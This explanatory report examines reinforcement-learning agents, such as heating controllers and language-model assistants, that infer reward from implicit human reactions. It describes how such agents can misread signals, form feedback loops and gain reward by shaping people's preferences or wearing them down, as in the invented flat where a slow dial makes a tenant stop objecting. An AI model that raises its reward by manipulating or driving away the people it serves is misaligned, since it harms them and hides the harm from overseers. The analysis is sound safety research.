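# Learning agents that change their environment on inferred human reward: risks, oversight and accountability

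## The loop from a person's reaction to a changed environment

Some automated systems change people's surroundings and learn what to change from how those people react. Google's support page *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a thermostat that learns from people's manual adjustments, changes the heating schedule to match and adds energy-saving temperatures to it. Writing software can learn similarly from the corrections a user makes to a draft. Both systems infer a rating from things people do anyway, such as turning a dial or deleting a sentence, without anyone rating them explicitly.

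Such systems are built on reinforcement learning, which is roughly learning by trial and error from a score. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and a learning agent learns at least part of how to choose them from experience. The *environment* is everything its actions can affect. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent picks an action in each situation. *Reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to make as large as possible over time, so a policy can give up some reward tonight and still have earned more in total by next month.

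A designer can write down a chess program's reward in advance (one for a win, zero for a loss), but not what will make a home comfortable for whoever lives in it. Designers therefore estimate that reward from people's reactions, which makes it an *inferred reward*. Reactions that people don't mean as ratings are called *implicit feedback*.

If the environment is everything the agent can affect, it includes the people whose reactions supply the reward. Heating a room changes what its occupants wear, where they sit and how often they adjust the thermostat. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) simulated a home that lost a point every time its occupant changed the temperature or humidity. The occupant was also a learning program. When the two ran together, the simulated occupant switched more often between resting, watching television and exercising,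 and spent longer on its settings. No real person took part, so the experiment only establishes that such a shift can happen. Some designs give the person a larger role from the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), for example, models the human as a second agent in the same environment, sharing a reward that at first only the human knows.

### What a person wants and what a system records

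A woman feels cold and turns a dial, and a program subtracts one from a running total. Her discomfort, her action and the change in the total are separate things, and a designer who treats them as one will eventually optimise the wrong one.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) formally separates what a person wants from how she reacts. A reward function, R^H, represents what she wants, and the agent never observes it. The agent does observe her reaction, x. How likely x is depends on R^H, on what the agent has done, and on anything else that influences how she reacts. Somebody then has to supply a mapping from x back to an estimate of reward, and the agent learns from that estimate.

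The step from reaction to inferred reward is unreliable. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and a reaction may come some time after the event or before it. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings set the viewers' own pay. Six of the researchers then watched the faces next to a disguised view of the game and tried to rank three kinds of event by value. Five did better than random guessing on average, but only one by a statistically reliable margin. Reading brain signals instead does not remove the problem. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) takes its signal from brainwaves, but the decoder still makes mistakes, and in bad cases it makes enough of them to derail training.

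Even a thermostat adjustment, which looks like a much clearer signal than a facial expression, can be hard to interpret. *CityLearn v2* (2024) cites a case study in which 7 of 20 occupants raised their thermostats at times that matched no environmental variable, including indoor and outdoor temperature. They presumably had reasons that the sensors did not record.

### Once round the loop

*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated heating and cooling controller that clearly shows each stage of the loop.

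1. The agent changes something. Every 15 minutes the controller switches the unit on or off, given the temperature, the electricity price, forecasts, in most versions whether anyone is home, and the overrides of the past four hours.
2. A person reacts, or doesn't. When the controller's choice is the wrong one for comfort, the simulated occupant may override it. The chance grows with the square of the distance from 22°C: one in four at 1.5 degrees off, near certainty at three.
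3. A formula turns the reaction into reward. Overrides count as a discomfort cost, and recent ones weigh most. A quarter-hour with somebody home and no override earns a small bonus. Electricity has its own cost.
4. The agent updates, so that actions which led to low reward become less likely.
5. The agent changes something else, the person reacts to the new conditions, and the cycle starts again.

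The reward at step three is −[β × discomfort + (1 − β) × energy], where the designer picks β, the weight on comfort. The formula contains many other design choices. As Liang and colleagues print it, for example, the discomfort term adds up only the *earlier* overrides when a new one arrives, so a single override after four hours without any adds no penalty beyond the lost bonus. That may be sensible, since everyone adjusts a thermostat occasionally, but the designer, rather than the person complaining, has decided how much one complaint counts.

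Real people also take time to react to a change. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, fitted a model to data from 27,764 smart thermostats and found that people who correct the setting by 2°F do so after about 30 minutes on average, while corrections of 8°F come after about 15 minutes. A controller that acts every 15 minutes may have acted twice more by the time a 2°F correction arrives, and can easily attribute the correction to the wrong action.

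Step four covers two different procedures. In one, the model stays fixed and only the system's estimate of the person's preferences changes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) applies this procedure to a writing assistant. When a user edits a draft substantially, a language model describes the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points". The system stores that description with the document's context and adds it to the instructions for similar documents. After a tiny edit, or none, it keeps the description it was already using. The user can read and correct the description.

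The other procedure retrains the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) trains the model either to imitate the edited text or to prefer it to the original. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial coding agent that its makers can retrain as often as every five hours.

The difference affects how easily people can find out what the system has learned and undo it. A sentence reading "prefers bullet points" is easy to inspect and delete, whereas retraining spreads the lesson over a great many parameters. Gao and colleagues also advise against retraining because developers test a model for safety before release, and later fine-tuning can invalidate those tests. The loop continues even when the model is frozen, because a new description changes the drafts, which leads to new edits.

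### Three people and a thermostat

The following case is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A company, the *provider*, develops and sells a heating controller that learns. A landlord, the *deployer*, installs it in a flat that Ruth, Owen and Karim share. The landlord pays the heating bill and so keeps any saving. Ruth works at a desk in the living room, gets cold and turns up the dial. Owen gets cold too, but he puts on a jumper and has never touched the dial. Karim is comfortable.

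The controller treats an override as disapproval and silence as approval. Each override costs 1 point, each quarter-hour without one earns 0.1 while somebody is home, and each quarter-hour of heating costs 0.2. Over a four-hour evening with somebody always in, that gives:

| Evening (illustrative) | Quarter-hours of heating | Overrides | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21°C, nobody touches the dial | 12 | 0 | −0.8 |
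| 18°C, Ruth overrides twice | 6 | 2 | −1.8 |
| 18°C, nobody touches the dial | 4 | 0 | +0.8 |

As long as Ruth keeps reaching for the dial, the warm evening scores better than the cold one. If she stops for any reason, the cold evening scores much better. Owen's shivering does not affect the score in any row.

Liang and colleagues add their bonus to keep the controller from making needless changes when nobody has objected. Counting silence as approval is reasonable in that comfortable people mostly do nothing, but uncomfortable people often leave the thermostat alone too. *Genie* (2016), a long-running study of office thermostats, found that most were seldom used and that occupants improvised when they were uncomfortable. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a method that scores silence as neutral, in which a trainer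 gives +0.5 or −0.5 and a missing response counts as 0. Scoring silence this way in the flat would change very little. Without the bonus, the three evenings score −2.4, −3.2 and −0.8, in the same order as before, because the energy term still favours any cold that nobody protests about.

Liang and colleagues' results contain a mild version of the problem. When they made the simulated occupant less likely to respond, the total cost fell slightly, because fewer overrides meant less recorded discomfort. The rooms had not become more comfortable; their average distance from 22°C stayed about the same. The controller also left the temperature outside the comfort range for 10.24% of occupied time, against 3.13% for a simple rule that heats or cools whenever people are in. That comparison is a bit harsh, because the 10.24% averages over versions that put little weight on comfort or had no occupancy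 data, and the simple rule ignores electricity prices. Still, a controller can evidently score well on overrides without keeping the room comfortable.

### Four failures, and a flatmate who leaves

Several things can go wrong in the flat, and they need different remedies.

In one example of a *misread reaction*, Ruth comes in soaked from the rain and turns up the dial, and the controller records 20°C as too cold for Tuesday evenings.

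Ruth and the controller form a *feedback loop*. The controller warms the flat after her overrides, she starts wearing a T-shirt indoors, and she then overrides at temperatures she would once have accepted.

An agent can increase its reward by influencing the person or the signal. For example, the controller lets the flat respond so slowly to the dial that Ruth stops using it, and her stopping raises the controller's reward.

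A *side effect*: long cold afternoons save energy and bring mould to Karim's bedroom wall, which no quantity in the reward measures.

Better inference would solve the wet coat problem but not the mould problem, since nobody turns a thermostat to report mould. The T-shirt spiral can develop even if the controller interprets every override correctly, because the problem is what causes the overrides. The spiral lowers the controller's reward through extra heating, whereas Ruth's resignation to the slow dial raises it.

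Suppose the overrides stop because Ruth has moved out. The landlord's dashboard shows a quieter, cheaper flat. Which failure is this?

If Ruth left for a job in another city, the controller has misread the absence of a reaction. It treats her silence as approval of 18°C when she isn't there. Owen and Karim may or may not be content at 18°C, and the silence is no better evidence about them than it was before. Many controllers could not detect that she had left. Liang and colleagues, using data from a home with several residents, merged everyone into a single signal that reads "unoccupied" only when all of them are out. In the flat, that signal would look much the same with two people as with three.

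If she left because the flat was cold, the controller's actions changed the data it learns from next, creating a feedback loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this mechanism for systems that recommend news and other content. Such a system can shift its own data by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away. If the users it serves worst leave, its performance can appear to improve.

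Whether the case also counts as influence is harder to settle, but three terms from Krueger and colleagues help. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the learning procedure would learn the behaviour given enough training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. The incentive to be rid of Ruth is present however the table is read, because the 18°C evening scores +0.8 without her and −1.8 with her. But a controller that learns only from the reward of the current quarter-hour would normally never connect a cold November with an empty room in February, so the incentive would probably not be revealed.

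The provider could reveal it by accident. Suppose the provider runs the controller in a thousand flats and each month replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, which is roughly how population-based training works. Flats whose most cold-sensitive tenants have left will score well, and their settings will spread. Krueger and colleagues saw a comparable effect in a simulated recommender, where adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier and further. They had designed the simulation so that interests could drift, and the training method changed how far the system exploited this.

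The override log is identical in all of these versions. Telling them apart requires the tenancy record, Ruth's account of why she left, and knowledge of how the provider selects its settings. The landlord probably has only the tenancy record. If the cold did drive Ruth out, the cost she bears for moving is also a side effect that the reward does not count.

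## Inferring reward from what people do, and misreading it

An override log lists what people did. Getting from there to what they wanted takes a rule, and the standard one comes from Bayesian statistics:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ (theta) describes what the person wants, for instance her preferred temperature. P(θ), the *prior*, is the probability the system assigns to θ before she acts. She is in situation s and takes action a. Q(s, a; θ) measures how well that action would serve her, including its later consequences, if θ were what she wanted. β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random and her actions carry no information about what she wants, while at a high β she almost always takes the best available option. P(θ | a) is the probability of θ after she has acted. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system rescales the results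 to add up to one.

Strictly, the probability that she takes action a is exp(βQ) for that action, divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all the actions she could have taken. That sum can differ from one θ to the next, so leaving it out can change the result. In an illustrative case, the room is at 18°C, and the controller starts with equal odds that Ruth prefers 21°C or 18°C. Turning up the dial is worth +1 to her if she prefers 21°C and −1 if she prefers 18°C. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, her turning up the dial raises the probability that she prefers 21°C from 50% to 73%. Without dividing by the sum, the result would be 88%, which is too confident. With the division and β = 3, it is 95%, so the conclusion depends a good deal on β, which the designer has to choose or estimate.

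Owen is cold too, but he leaves the dial alone. That is also an action, and the same arithmetic gives a 73% chance that he prefers 18°C. The designer can weaken this inference by assuming that touching the dial carries a penalty, such as the walk across the room or an argument about the bill. If the penalty is 1 point, the probability falls to 64%. But someone has to guess the penalty, and it's probably different for Owen and Ruth.

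The rule assumes that people mostly act in their own interest, make small mistakes more often than large ones, and understand what their actions will do. Researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*, because the formula has the same form as one the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used for the energy of particles. Ordinary behaviour can break these assumptions. If someone sets the dial to 28°C because she thinks the room will warm up faster, the agent would wrongly infer that she likes 28°C.

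### A shared reward that only one player knows

In an *assistance game*, the assistant has to work out what the person wants. The game has a set of situations, a set of actions for each player, and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that both receive after every step, where s is the situation, a^H is the person's action and a^R is the assistant's. Only the person knows θ, which represents what she wants. The assistant chooses its actions based on what both have done so far, and aims to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Watching the person, or waiting to see what she does next, can therefore increase that total by helping the assistant infer θ. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this setup also removes the incentive for deception, since the assistant's reward depends on θ rather than on the person's opinion of its work.

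Earlier researchers had solved only toy versions of the game, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a simulator of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house, but only the person sees the blueprint. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each of which can hold one of ten block types (counting air), and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

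Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO easily built a house when it had the blueprint, but as an assistant without the blueprint it built nothing useful. A simulated person took about 200 building actions alone and 203 with the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depended on the person's moves as well as the assistant's, and an assistant unsure of the plan will get some blocks wrong even when it makes its best guess. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data was that touching blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learned to leave them alone before it had learned to guess blueprints. When they scored the assistant only on its own moves and added a training term that favoured correct blocks, it built about 7% of the house.

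In AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, one part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each space and another predicts the person's next move. A search procedure then uses both predictions to compare possible moves. With this assistant, the simulated person took 158 actions instead of about 200, the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

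Sixteen people then each built one house five times: first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Several noticed how it handled corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. An assistant can infer that much from a single action only if it has already learned a good deal about what people tend to want. AssistanceZero learned what houses tend to look like by training in a simulator that held the true blueprint for every practice game, but nobody has an equivalent record of what thousands of tenants truly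 wanted from their heating.

The experiment also tested the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player with recordings of 18 games played by five people. One model, trained to maximise reward with some randomness, approximates a Boltzmann-rational player. It predicted real moves worst of the eight, and it finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted moves much better but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The best compromise was a model that searched for rewarding moves while staying close to the imitated behaviour. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising model also did worst when paired with the other models. Five players are a small sample, and people have fewer ways to be unpredictable when using a thermostat than when building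 a house, but Boltzmann rationality can't be taken for granted as a description of how people behave.

### How often the signals are wrong

A system can also misread a reaction by measuring it badly. Wearable sensors are one of the more promising replacements for the thermostat dial, since they would detect Owen's cold hands whether or not he complains. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) describes comfort models trained separately for each of 14 people. The models used heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature close to the body and, in most versions, the weather outside to predict whether the person would want the room cooler, warmer or unchanged.

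The models were right about 70% of the time on average, but the figure ranged from 39% for one person to 93% for another. The model that was right 93% of the time had a Cohen's kappa of 0, which means it did no better than chance agreement (a kappa of 1 would be perfect). Another person's model was right 89% of the time and also had a kappa of 0. A model gets scores like these if it always predicts the same answer for someone who nearly always has the same opinion. It would be wrong in the few hours when the heating ought to change.

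Ihianle and colleagues then trained controllers using these models, but did not heat any rooms because their data contained no indoor temperatures. The controller chose a hypothetical temperature change, up or down, and the comfort model estimated how likely the person was to want no further change. The reward was that estimate minus penalties for large or frequent changes. The same model was therefore used both to infer what the person wanted and to score the controller's choices. If the model wrongly predicts that a cold person is comfortable, a controller built this way will be rewarded for leaving that person cold.

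Signals from the brain seem more direct. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) uses *error-related potentials*, electrical responses in the brain that occur when somebody notices a mistake. A decoder converts a stretch of EEG, a recording of brainwaves, into a probability p that the viewer has just noticed an error. The robot's reward combines 1 − p with signals for completing the task and for collisions. A simulated robot arm trained this way learned to move a can past obstacles, and its performance often came close to that of an arm trained on a detailed hand-written reward, even though the decoder did barely better than chance for some people. The brainwaves were old recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Nobody was watching this arm, so the experiment mainly tests how much decoding noise a learner can tolerate.

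Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Those changes lag a few seconds behind the event that caused them, which makes it harder to tell which of a robot's movements the person was reacting to.

A decoder that is only slightly better than guessing can still train a robot. Suppose it is right 55% of the time regardless of what the robot does. A good movement then earns a point 55% of the time and a bad one 45%, so with enough repetitions the good movement earns more points. Noise of this kind mostly slows learning. Errors that depend on the robot's own behaviour do more damage. If viewers smile whenever the robot fumbles and the system counts smiles as approval, more data will only strengthen the false inference that people like fumbling.

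*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains personal assistants using the user's next reply. Another language model, the judge, scores the assistant's action as +1, 0 or −1 based on that reply. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. A repeated request, for example, probably means that the user is dissatisfied. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a hint, and training pushes the assistant towards the answer it would have given with that hint.

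The test users for OpenClaw-RL were language models in three roles. A student didn't want his homework to look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. When one assistant served all three, it needed about 10 sessions on average before it reliably met their preferences without prompting. With the votes alone it needed 14, and with the hints alone about 30. This is quick, but each preference was for something a simple text check could find, such as bold type, a minimum length or a phrase like "well done!". Repeated voting also cancels out only a judge's inconsistency, so it can't correct a judge that always mistakes good manners for satisfaction.

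### When nobody reacts

Many changes draw no reaction at all, and what the system assumes about those cases can outweigh everything that people do express. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with the *potential-outcome* framework, a notation from causal statistics. Y* is 1 if a user likes a chatbot's answer and 0 if she doesn't. T is 1 if she is disposed to give feedback on it and 0 if she isn't. The system observes only Y, for example whether she copied the answer:

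Y = Y* × T

A copy requires both. A missing copy could mean that she disliked the answer, that she had no reason to copy it, or both. T also varies with the kind of conversation. People copy useful facts into documents, but they rarely copy casual chat, however much they enjoy it. A system that counts every missing copy as dislike will therefore underrate casual chat.

The flat has the same problem in reverse, since its controller counts silence as approval. Suppose the controller makes 100 changes in a month and the occupants welcome 70 of them. They object to 12 of the 30 unwelcome ones (40%), so the controller records 88% approval. The table compares this month with two others. All the numbers are illustrative.

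| Month (illustrative) | Unwelcome changes | Objections | Recorded approval | Real approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People object to 40% of unwelcome changes | 30 | 12 | 88% | 70% |
| The controller halves its unwelcome changes | 15 | 6 | 94% | 85% |
| People tire and object to only 10% | 30 | 3 | 97% | 70% |

In the last row, only recorded approval has improved, and it has improved by more than it would have if the controller had made half as many mistakes. A provider choosing between two versions of the software by recorded approval would ship the one that had worn people out.

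The correction is easy if someone knows how often people object to changes they don't want. If they object to 40% of them, twelve objections imply 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 unwelcome changes. Without that rate, three objections could mean 30 unwelcome changes if occupants are tired of objecting, or only three if they object every time.

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues propose, tries to estimate both unknowns. One estimator predicts from the text whether the user liked an answer, and another predicts whether she would react. The method then divides each silent case among the three explanations. If a user likes 70 of 100 answers, copies 40% of those and copies none of the others, she leaves 72 uncopied, including 42 that she likes. The method therefore gives each uncopied answer a 58% chance of having been liked, instead of counting it as disliked.

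The test used three collections of rated answers, with some of the ratings hidden to imitate silence. On one collection, UltraFeedback, treating silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings, while ImplicitRM explained 52%. ImplicitRM's advantage shrank as feedback became more complete.

However, the proof that the method is unbiased holds only if the estimated shares of the groups are already correct. Reactions alone can't establish this, because they depend only on the product of the two probabilities. In the training formulas as printed, the estimators for liking and reacting are even interchangeable, so swapping them would fit the data equally well. Telling them apart requires data from outside the reaction log. For instance, a provider could ask occupants directly about a random sample of changes, which would give the 70% without any assumption about why people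 stay silent, as long as they answer.

### Thanks for trying

ImplicitRM also treats every positive reaction, such as copying an answer, as proof that the user liked it. Spoken and written reactions are less reliable, because people thank assistants that have failed them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) measured how such thanks affect a system that learns from its users every night.

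The learner was a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters in most runs and 1.7 billion in some. Each day it attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were worth learning from. Each night the system trained a small set of additional weights on those attempts and on recent lessons from earlier nights, leaving the original model unchanged. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, the longest lasting a year, and mainly varied the judge.

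Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for and buys a requested product. The table gives the average exam score, out of 100, after 14 days. "Plain" users reacted directly to the outcome or stayed silent, and "realistic" users could also be vague or polite about a failure.

| Judge | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
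| The user's stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| No learning | Plain | 14.2 |
| Separate reader of reactions, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

Each figure averages only four or five widely varying runs. Models that judged their own work improved to an average of 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. Giving them the user's words as well didn't prevent this. In the year-long version, those runs peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5, while a run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. The comparison is imperfect because every judge except the true outcome also triggered second attempts, some of which became lessons.

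Kongsilp proposed the separate reader, a second small model that stayed fixed throughout, so the learner couldn't alter how it would be judged. The reader's input was the request, what the user did next and what the user said, but not the purchase itself. Version 1 worked reasonably well with plain users. Version 2 was tested with realistic users, and three of its five runs dropped to between 0 and 3 after a single night.

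For example, in one lesson from such a night, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left. Version 2 gave this the highest possible score with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became training material. In the collapsed runs, all five bad lessons learned on the first night had the same form. Training on these failures made the model fail more often, which gave the judge more failures to misread.

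Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then classifies the verdict. On 2,622 reactions recorded in earlier runs, version 2 mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, while version 3 mistook 1.0%. The test somewhat favours version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the failure and included an almost identical sentence in its labelling guide. Because version 3 is more cautious, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with version 2's 70%.

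Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs judged by the true outcome. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0. By day 60 the other four had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. Having so few attempts to learn from might explain it, but runs in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

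Across 97 of the WebShop runs, the share of a run's lessons that came from failed attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its score on day 14, where −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always scored lower. Kongsilp acknowledges that this overstates the case, because a run that has already collapsed can only produce failures to learn from. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 when the runs judged by the true outcome are excluded. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those finished between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, the only one to finish below 28 had never learned from anything.

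These scores are a poor basis for predicting how large commercial assistants would behave, because the models were tiny, the users were simulated, and nearly all that a model learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase. It bought something in 19% of exam tasks at the start and in 99% after two weeks of learning from the true outcome, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A "collapsed" model had stopped buying. One or two bad examples can probably undo such a simple habit more easily than a complex skill. But the misreading doesn't seem limited to small models. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled reactions for version 3 mistook about half of the politely unhappy ones for approval, although it had written them itself.

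### What the customer could not see

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database the customer never sees. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely because they believed it had done what they asked. Version 3 interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent.

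The three runs of the larger model fell from completing 23% of all exam tasks to 4%. Bad lessons don't account for the whole drop, since runs that learned only from genuine successes also fell, to 13%. That may be because about three quarters of those successes were airline tasks and the model got worse at everything else. With three runs on each side, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearer on the airline tasks, where the larger model completed 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from thanks.

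Reading reactions better can't fix this, because a customer's reaction carries no information about the outcome that she lacked. The outcome affects her reaction through what she sees. If a cancelled booking and an uncancelled one produce the same reassuring message, they will produce the same mix of reactions. Her thanks are then equally probable in both cases, so under Bayes' rule they don't change the odds that the booking was cancelled.

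Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do instead of what they say, because actions "carry no courtesy". Someone who gives up politely still hasn't bought anything. Actions can also reveal an outcome later, when the customer finds the flight on her card statement and calls back, although by then the model may have spent weeks training on her thanks. But actions can be ambiguous too, as Owen's untouched dial shows, and they reflect only what the person knows at the time. Ruth comes home at six to a living room at 21°C and leaves the dial alone. She would do the same whether the heating had come on at half past five or at noon, and the difference would appear only on the meter.

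## Feedback loops between the agent's changes and the signal it learns from

Even if the controller in the flat could always correctly infer what temperature its occupants preferred, whoever touched the dial, it could still shift their preferences in a direction nobody chose, because what they prefer today depends partly on the temperatures it set last month.

Let π_t be the agent's policy during period t, and D_t the data it collects in that period. The agent uses both to learn its next policy, π_{t+1}. There is a feedback loop if a different π_t would have produced different data, and those data would have led to a different π_{t+1}. The loop can exist even if the agent does not aim at this effect and interprets the data correctly.

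### A flat that cools without more complaints

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the three flatmates count as one person. Let x be the controller's setpoint, the temperature it keeps the room at, and y the temperature the occupants prefer. Both start at 21°C. At each step, which could be a day, both change:

x moves by 0.3(y − x) − 0.1

y moves by 0.1(x − y)

The controller moves the room temperature 30% of the way towards the temperature the occupants prefer, then lowers it by a tenth of a degree to save energy. The occupants adapt by dressing more warmly or getting used to the room, so their preference moves 10% of the way towards the actual temperature.

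Call the gap g = y − x. In one step y changes by −0.1g and x by 0.3g − 0.1, so

new g = g − 0.1g − (0.3g − 0.1) = 0.6g + 0.1

The gap stops changing when g = 0.6g + 0.1, which gives g = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25°C. It comes within 1% of that value after ten steps. Both temperatures still fall by 0.025°C a step at that gap, because x changes by 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 = −0.025 and y by −0.1 × 0.25 = −0.025.

The terms in g cancel, so x + 3y falls by exactly 0.1 at every step, from 84 to 74 after 100 steps. With y = x + 0.25, this gives 4x + 0.75 = 74, and the room is at about 18.3°C. Measured discomfort, which is the gap, has been practically flat for 90 steps.

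If the occupants don't adapt, y stays at 21 and x stops moving when 0.3g = 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.33°C and the room at about 20.7°C. Recorded discomfort is therefore lower in the flat that ended up more than two degrees colder, at 0.25 against 0.33. A provider that compared the two flats on discomfort and heating costs would think the colder one better on both.

The controller had the exact value of y, and its rule contains no term for changing what people want. The drift needs both the energy-saving pull and the adaptation. Without the pull, any gap shrinks by 40% a step and both temperatures settle. With both the pull and the adaptation, x is constant only when the gap is 0.33 and y only when it is zero, so the temperatures never settle. If the pull ran the other way, both temperatures would climb by 0.025°C a step, a simple version of the spiral in which Ruth ends up wearing a T-shirt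 indoors.

The model is too simple to predict temperatures in a real flat. After 1,000 steps it would put the living room at −4°C. If the occupants' preference also moves back towards 21°C, by 5% of the remaining distance at each step, the drift ends with the room at 20.0°C and the preference at 20.3°C. How far the preference drifts in a loop like this depends on how strongly something outside the loop holds it in place, and the controller's data contain little information about that.

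### Stable policies and optimal ones

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment has fixed rules. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next situation, given the present one and the agent's action, and a *reward function* gives the reward. The agent's policy influences which situations come up, but not the rules. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) drops this assumption and lets both functions depend on the policy in use. For example, people used to 21°C override a heating agent that chooses 19°C, but they stop doing so once the agent's policy has accustomed them to 19°C.

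Write M(π) for the environment that policy π produces, and V(π′, M(π)) for the total reward that a policy π′ would earn there, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Two definitions of a good policy then come apart:

- π is *performatively stable* if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every π′. It is the best policy for the environment it produces.
- π is *performatively optimal* if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every π′. It is the best policy once each policy's own effect on the environment counts.

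Mandal and colleagues show the difference between a stable policy and an optimal one with a single situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy picks a with probability θ, then a yields a reward of ½ − εθ and b yields ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Picking a occasionally is rather like maintenance, because it yields less itself but raises the reward for b. With ε = 0.2, a policy that always picks b gets 0.5 a step, and it is stable because a would also yield 0.5 in that environment. The optimal policy picks a 25% of the time and averages 0.525. But in the data it generates, a yields 0.45 and b yields 0.55, so an agent that retrains on those data will stop picking a, and its reward will fall back to 0.5.

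In retraining, the developer generally deploys a policy, collects data from the environment it produces, finds the best policy for those data, and deploys that one. The process can settle only when the policy in use is already the best one for the current environment, which is the definition of stability. Data from one environment can't show what a different policy would have turned it into, so a procedure that treats each new batch as coming from a fixed environment can't search for the optimum, which is the policy that performs best in the environment it produces.

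However, "optimal" refers only to recorded reward. Suppose the controller's reward falls with heating costs and with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one the occupants prefer. Suppose also that the controller cannot go below 16°C and that the occupants adapt fully before each retraining. Each retraining treats their current preference as fixed and settles slightly below it. The occupants adapt, the next retraining goes lower, and eventually the flat reaches 16°C, where the policy is stable. The optimal policy is also 16°C, because fully adapted occupants leave no gap at any temperature, so only heating costs affect the reward. Retraining gets there gradually without accounting for adaptation, whereas an agent that accounted for it would go there directly. Replacing a stable policy with an optimal one therefore does not help the tenants if the reward omits what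 they are losing, and it can give the agent a reason to change what they want.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the model and the data react to each other. For systems that only make predictions, *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that retraining converges if the product of two numbers is below 1: how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, and how far the best model can shift when the data change by one unit. Each round of changes is then smaller than the last. No weaker bound of this kind would guarantee convergence.

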